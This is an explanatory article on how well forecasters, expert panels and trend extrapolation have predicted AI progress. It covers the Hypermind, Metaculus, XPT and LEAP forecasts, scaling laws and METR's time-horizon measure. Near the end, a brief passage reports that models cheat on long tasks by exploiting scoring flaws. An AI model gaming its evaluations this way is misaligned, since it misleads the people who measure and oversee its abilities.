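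The commercial successes came about three years later, only partly because of the market. Songs and novels were also harder technical problems than essays, because a song needs convincing vocals and instruments as well as words, and a novel needs a plot that holds together for hundreds of pages. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for novels. Fine-tuning a model on one author's works and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the human work of turning the text into a publishable book, which a 450-word test can't measure either.

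## Forecasting contests: experts, superforecasters and the public

People who run AI forecasting contests tend to ask about benchmark scores, which depend less on taste than questions such as whether AI can write a best-seller. Contestants estimate the probability of each range of scores and can usually win money for accuracy. Some contests ask several kinds of people the same questions, so we can check whether knowing about AI makes forecasts more accurate.

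### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In the summer of 2021 Steinhardt's research group ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. A third tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth measured how often it classified small pictures correctly after someone had subtly altered them to fool it.

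| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on two of the four questions, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more only about one time in twenty.

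AI did worse than forecast on only one benchmark, the altered pictures. Steinhardt found this worrying, because resisting deliberate tricks is a safety property, whereas the other three benchmarks measure ability. But a shortfall of four percentage points on one benchmark is weak evidence that safety is lagging in general.

According to Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who introduced the MATH benchmark in January 2021 found that the best model solved about 7% of the problems and that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. They thought substantial progress would need better methods as well as larger models. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. The Hypermind forecasters expected AI to reach 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was wildly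 fast. AI reached 50.3% three years before that date.

### A record set on the last day

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model that Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. To make it, Google had further trained PaLM on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva attempted each problem many times, writing out its working step by step, and the researchers took the most common final answer. Others had used these methods before, but together they raised the best score on MATH from about 7% to 50%.

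If Google had published one day later, the best score at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. But the forecasters predicted only 21% for June 2023, so they would have been badly wrong a year later anyway. The MMLU result didn't depend on Google's timing, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record in March.

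The forecasters may not have tried very hard. The prize for each benchmark was $5,000 spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a range a forecaster could enter. Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

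Better-paid forecasters with better tools still underestimated progress. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They could enter any range they liked. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they had given AI only about a one-in-four chance of doing better than that by 2026.

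The forecasters could have been less certain, because researchers had tried so few methods on MATH. At the time, the published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the step-by-step working or the repeated attempts that Minerva used. Those models' low scores were little evidence of how much better a different method might do.

### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast and so slightly lower than he had expected. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at his 66th percentile and so slightly higher than he had expected. Two results near the middle are a good sign, but they can't establish that a forecaster is well calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster's results are as likely to land at the 5th percentile as at the 50th.

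In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranks the Metaculus crowd first, just ahead of himself, and the Hypermind forecasters last. When he published his forecasts in July 2022, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%. He said then that this seemed too low, because just combining the advantages of Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74%. The Hypermind forecasters had another month to revise their numbers, but the score was still far outside their range, for the second year running. On MATH, though, Hypermind's range was narrower than Steinhardt's and included the result.

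One participant suspected that Hypermind's display of the current score had drawn less informed forecasters towards low numbers. He said he hadn't forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. Contests lose some of their best-informed forecasters this way, since people who have seen an unreleased model usually must keep quiet about it.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He called his reasoning on MATH "good but not great". He had expected the gains to come from more mathematical training text, better prompting and improved ways of choosing among a model's answers. The new record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained on the model's own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. OpenAI did this to get solutions in a tidy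 format, but Steinhardt guesses that this training accounted for about 8 of the 18 points he was trying to explain. He had also forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new model might have less mathematical training than the old one.

Even a benchmark score can be disputed. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. Some people wanted to count this score, but others objected that the original contests ban calculators and that a program can sometimes find an answer by trying a thousand possibilities. Counting it would have raised the result by almost 15 points, which is more than most of the errors in that year's forecasts.

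After the first round, Steinhardt thought, based on informal conversations, that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. The second round changed his opinion, because researchers who wrote down numbers and had a small financial incentive to be accurate did better than the generalists. He notes that experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

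### The Metaculus tournament

The forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 covered benchmarks, computing power, research output and economic measures. Forecasters predicted, for example, how many calculations per second a dollar spent on graphics chips would buy, how many papers would appear in a given branch of machine learning, and the market value of technology companies.

Prieto analysed the 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts, since outcomes fell about equally often in every part of the predicted ranges. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and publications, and these errors offset each other in the overall result. Its economic forecasts were also slightly too high, though this could be due to chance.

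Prieto is wary of the obvious interpretation, that AI systems were improving quickly on tests while the rest of the world responded slowly. One set of computing questions used a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and often have little to do with AI. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast the field is growing. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they did not cover most of the boom that followed.

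The forecasts were poor on the whole. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 across all the site's resolved questions of this type. It did no better than an even spread on about 30% of the questions. Prize money evidently wasn't enough to produce good forecasts, though the questions may also have been harder than usual.

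Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and accuracy was no higher on questions with 100 forecasters than on those with 25. An earlier set of AI questions on Metaculus, answered by some of the site's best forecasters and by AI safety specialists, had averaged 1.77. That suggests the choice of forecasters matters more than their number, but the earlier set had just 11 questions, which were different from the later ones.

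When the crowd expected too much, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more than half the time. Prieto found no common cause behind the largest misses, and none of them was caused by a last-minute record like Minerva's.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many shorter-term developments in those fields. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

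By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI systems could do. Three were about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

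| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The table's rows cover two kinds of question. Olympiad gold by 2025 either happens or doesn't, so we can give the forecasts a Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, which are both terrible. A benchmark can end up at any score, and even a perfect forecaster would on average give only a 50% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one. If the table's percentages are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least that high, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast, just inside a 90% interval (the 5th to the 95th percentile).

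On any one benchmark, the superforecasters' forecasts were too low but not wildly overconfident. The stronger evidence against them is that their forecasts were too low on all four questions. This is still weaker evidence than four separate errors would be, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four.

Some of the error arose because forecasters had missed news that was already public. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts later. The AI experts' early forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had already heard of Minerva. At least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress on MATH again.

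Metaculus users also expected olympiad gold later than it came. After Minerva, they moved their expected date from about ten years away to about seven, but it took only three years.

Discussion didn't always make forecasts more accurate. When participants forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, the experts started out much higher than the superforecasters. After debating the question, the experts lowered their forecasts a lot, which made them less accurate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Planned Obsolescence gives the final forecasts as $100 million to $180 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so training costs reached the bottom of that range about seven years early.

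This is compatible with the Metaculus tournament, in which forecasters overestimated computing power, because those questions were about the price of computing and the size of the world's supercomputers. The XPT question was about how much a single company would pay to train one model, an amount that can rise quickly when investors are enthusiastic, even if chips improve slowly.

### How much expertise helped

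Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but across all 38 resolved questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance.

Superforecasters and experts both greatly overestimated progress in two climate technologies, and the experts were further off. The price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

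The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated carbon capture, so general caution is unlikely to explain their AI misses. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. People may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, which would make AI experts look well informed when progress is rapid. But knowing about Minerva was a real advantage. Too few questions have resolved to show how much optimism and knowledge each contributed to the AI experts' accuracy.

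Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The sample's average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put a typical member of the sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The participants had months to work on their forecasts and could read one another's arguments, so the gap probably reflects effort as well as skill.

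Individual participants, even the specialists, didn't beat simple algorithms that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. It may have slightly outperformed the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the algorithm that continued the trend.

The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that always predicts no change will do well on whether a country uses a nuclear weapon next year, but it would have done very badly on predicting scores on the MATH benchmark. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about forecasting in general, but it doesn't mean that people should have assumed AI wouldn't improve.

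The institute also could not use accuracy on the short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe, because the participants who scored best were about as worried about human extinction as the rest.

In a 2025 study of biological risks, the institute asked biosecurity experts when an AI system would match a team of human specialists on a test of technical knowledge. The typical answer was several years in the future, but tests showed that an existing model had already done it. Like the respondents to Grace's 2022 survey who treated poker as a future milestone, these experts seem to have made the more basic mistake of misjudging what AI could already do. Their expertise in biology didn't mean they had kept up with the latest language models.

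### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most contests question people once or twice. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to survey the same people every month for three years, so that it could compare their accuracy and track how their views changed. The 339 experts in its first surveys were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, nearly four times as long as Grace's first survey took, and panellists explained their answers in writing.

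The public expected less from AI than the experts did on 71% of the comparable forecasts and more on 21%. The median expert predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median member of the public said 12%. Experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and the public gave 22%. Most of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so less engaged people might give different answers.

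Superforecasters' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the questions, and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. They predicted that self-driving cars would account for only 8% of trips, a lower share than even the public predicted. However, they expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expected 25%.

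The experts' forecasts hardly differed by profession. The institute ran 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Forecasts from economists and AI company employees varied far more within each group than between the two, though people often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and that AI company employees are enthusiastic.

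### Early results from the panel

LEAP is new, and most of its questions run to 2030 or later, but some of its forecasts have already proved wrong. One concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, some of which might take a doctoral student days. In mid-2025 the median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, above both forecasts with more than four years left.

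The public was further off than the experts, as in the XPT, but the difference between the groups was small compared with their shared error. A minority did foresee something like this, with 23% of the experts and 6% of the public giving a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030. In hindsight, the panel was also cautious about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem. On the hard programming problems described earlier, AI reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

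The panel also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. This miss is easier to excuse, because the institute had shown the panellists a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early draft of a research paper. A later version of the paper implied that the figure had already been about 4.1% in November 2024. Even panellists who expected use to double in about a year would have forecast only 4% from the number they were given.

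These few conspicuous questions don't measure the whole panel's accuracy. Questions about benchmarks also resolve sooner than most questions about social effects, so early results will tend to come from the kind of question where people have underestimated AI most.

### Changing their minds

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey, on how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated an average from these.

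| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so their gap with the experts grew. The level that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

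Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the same survey, artificial general intelligence meant a commercial system that does nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals, at a reasonable price. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts for AI completing eight-hour software tasks.

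Although the average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 rose, nearly three-quarters of the returning panellists stayed within one level of their previous forecast. After the same nine months of news, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. It is too early to say whether these revisions were improvements, because AI's importance in 2040 can't be settled before then and may still be disputed when the year comes.

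### A question about other people's answers

The most contentious question in LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues first reported the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match it.

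Those two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. She should then expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). If she expected the panel to be worse at recognising rapid progress, her answer would change even though her view of AI had not. It is unclear how many panellists noticed the distinction, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread the question.

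After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the wording in its paper but defended the design, saying it needed a way to score the answers. In 2030 people may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Wanting scorable answers is reasonable, though a second question asking for each expert's own view would have avoided much of the confusion. The spring 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also depended on the panel's future opinion, but it asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the answers were probabilities.

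Critics also complained that the slow scenario wasn't slow. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. The institute replied that they only had to choose the closest match, and that some people had complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario. The dispute affects one question out of 18 and doesn't affect the FrontierMath forecasts, which can be checked against a number.

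### When the forecasters became the benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute also compares how well people and AI systems forecast, using a benchmark called ForecastBench. In autumn 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second, behind the superforecasters. A year later it had fallen to 22nd, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* By extending the AI systems' trend in a straight line, the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

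In early 2026 the institute asked the LEAP panel when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the institute's summary of the answers and said "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a stake in the question.

The institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, a few months before the central projection and well inside the interval. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and agrees that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes such systems, but only a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably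 true at the time.

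## Extrapolating trends: what is predictable and what is not

In the 2022 tournament, an algorithm that continued current trends did about as well as the participants' combined forecast. Extrapolation works only for some measures of AI. A few have followed the same curve for years, while others have stayed flat and then jumped.

### Scaling laws and GPT-4

The steadiest trend is in a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI used a scaling law of this form:

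L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computing used in training and L is the final loss. The constant b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. c is a floor on the loss, because even a perfect model can't predict the next word with certainty when the writer could have continued in several ways. Researchers find the constants by training small models and fitting a curve to their losses.

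The gains are regular but slow. If b is −0.05, for example, ten times as much computing multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving that part would take about a million times as much computing.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of the training data. It extrapolated from a curve fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and used no partial results from GPT-4's training. The prediction was very accurate. No survey or contest has produced a comparably accurate forecast, but OpenAI had an unusual advantage because it had designed its training methods to behave predictably and used the same ones at every size.

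Predicting a model's loss isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In 2021 nostalgebraist suggested that most of the abilities people care about might depend on the last small reductions in loss before it reaches its lowest possible value, and that these differences might be too small to measure.

OpenAI therefore also tried to predict a score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a similar law:

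−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

On this scale, going from solving a problem 1% of the time to 10% is as big a step as going from 10% to 100%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. Nearly all the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The test left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only on problems that smaller models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It can therefore predict that a model will do something more reliably, but not when a model will first do something that no smaller model has done. OpenAI published these predictions with the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it made others that failed.

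Extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-4 on a task called hindsight neglect. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did better than the smaller models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the task is to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The model first sees solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then gets a case where luck went the other way, such as someone who risks $50 on a 5% chance of winning $10, and wins. The bet was a bad one, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge by results will approve of it.

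### How smooth progress can look sudden

Many useful tasks have several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model has the same chance of getting each of a task's 20 steps right and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of finishing the task is the per-step chance raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
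| 99% | 82% |

When a task takes many steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% can take it from failing almost every time to succeeding most of the time. Someone who measured only finished tasks would miss the smaller improvement in single steps behind that jump. Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

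This arithmetic is behind much of the dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used that term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted the smooth fall in loss with abrupt gains on particular tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of these sums right, and the full version, with 175 billion, got about 80%.

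Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 90% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how close the digits were to the correct answer, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement.

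Schaeffer's explanation of the jumps is convincing, but it only partly helps forecasters. A sum is usually useful only if every digit is right, so the all-or-nothing measure that jumps is often the one that matters in practice. To predict a jump, forecasters need to have tracked the smoother measure in advance and know how it relates to success on the whole task. Few people were doing this before GPT-4. In late 2022, *gpt-4 prediction* described the BIG-Bench results as having almost no reliable pattern. Some tasks improved steadily with model size, some stayed at zero and then "turned on", and some stayed at the same middling score throughout.

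*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probability that models put on wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer's probability from 10% to 20%, but raises the most tempting wrong answer's from 5% to 25%. The larger model is better at predicting the correct text, but it picks the wrong option. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of every answer will change, including the wrong ones.

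### Newer attempts to predict scores

Researchers have since improved their methods for predicting benchmark scores. They usually predicted an intermediate quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer, from the amount of computing, and then predicted the score from that quantity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes predicting the score directly from the amount of computing. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates a few underlying abilities that affect scores on many benchmarks, so that results on one benchmark help to predict results on another. It also allows for differences between families of models.

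*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict a model's future scores from its past scores and detailed prediction errors. On 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that weren't in its training data.

These errors are tiny compared with the 37 points by which the Hypermind forecasters missed on MATH, but the problem is also much easier. The network uses a model's scores from earlier in training to predict its later ones. The Hypermind forecasters had to guess which models companies would build in the following year, and how. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), scores often follow simple laws under controlled conditions but are much noisier otherwise. It also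 cites evidence that training models on the kind of task in a test can make their scores look more predictable.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmark scores have a maximum, so a trend in scores has to end even if the models keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

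METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI system attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the system has to be more reliable.

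A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

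When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time is d and the horizon today is H₀, the rule gives this horizon after a time t:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

The 20-step example suggests why growth might take this form. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing between six and seven steps in a row. At 99%, that rises to 69 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the tasks a model can manage about ten times longer, so if errors fall by a constant percentage each year, the horizon will grow by a constant factor each year. This explanation is too simple, though, because GPT-5 always fails at some two-hour tasks and always succeeds at others, which wouldn't happen if it had the same chance of error at every step.

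### One trend, three doubling times

The forecast depends heavily on where the trend begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table shows the forecast each doubling time gives for one year later, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
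|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

All three forecasts continue a measured trend, but the highest is nearly five times the lowest. Recent data are more relevant if the trend has changed, but a short period includes fewer models, so the estimated trend is noisier. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to about twelve.

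METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the figure is a 50% horizon, the trend since 2023 came closest to predicting this result. But the comparison is rough, because the new tasks are different and most of their human times are estimates.

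Forecasts based on these trends have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, so progress had sped up, but without the large jump those arguments had suggested.

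On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and her new guess was over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the working-week figure is comparable, her January median was too low and her March guess may prove too high.

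### The panel's forecast for 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The experts forecast a 2.27-fold increase over 255 days, or 1.18 doublings. That is one doubling about every 216 days (seven months), a little slower than the long-run trend and much slower than the recent ones. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so we can apply its doubling times here. The trend since 2019 would have given a forecast of about 3.7 hours, the trend since 2023 about 5.8 hours, and the trend since 2024 about 11 hours.

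On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December, and nearly all the growth the experts had expected over more than eight months had appeared within 18 days. Some of this was due to measurement delay. METR takes at least a week or two to evaluate a model, so Mythos Preview probably existed before the survey opened, and the true starting point was higher than 1.5 hours.

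The experts' median date of 2030 for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was more cautious still. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every 216 days, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was much closer. The experts may have expected the trend to slow, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

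It is hard to say how far off the 2026 forecast will be because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had published no 80% horizon for several of the newest models as of October. One estimate, based on converting models' scores on other benchmarks into time horizons, is 26.7 hours for 1 September, nearly eight times the experts' forecast. The writer Ramez Naam cites that number as an example of an extrapolation that no longer reflects how AI performs at work.

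### How much the horizon measures

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. When it added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra writes that the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

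Long tasks also give models more opportunity to cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to some of these problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the percentage growth from one model to the next stays the same.

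Changing the tasks has a bigger effect. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for existing models also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of less than four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, had one of an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration from 2024 may have come from crossing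 this easier range. It can't explain the rapid growth afterward, because the leading models were past the range by 2025.

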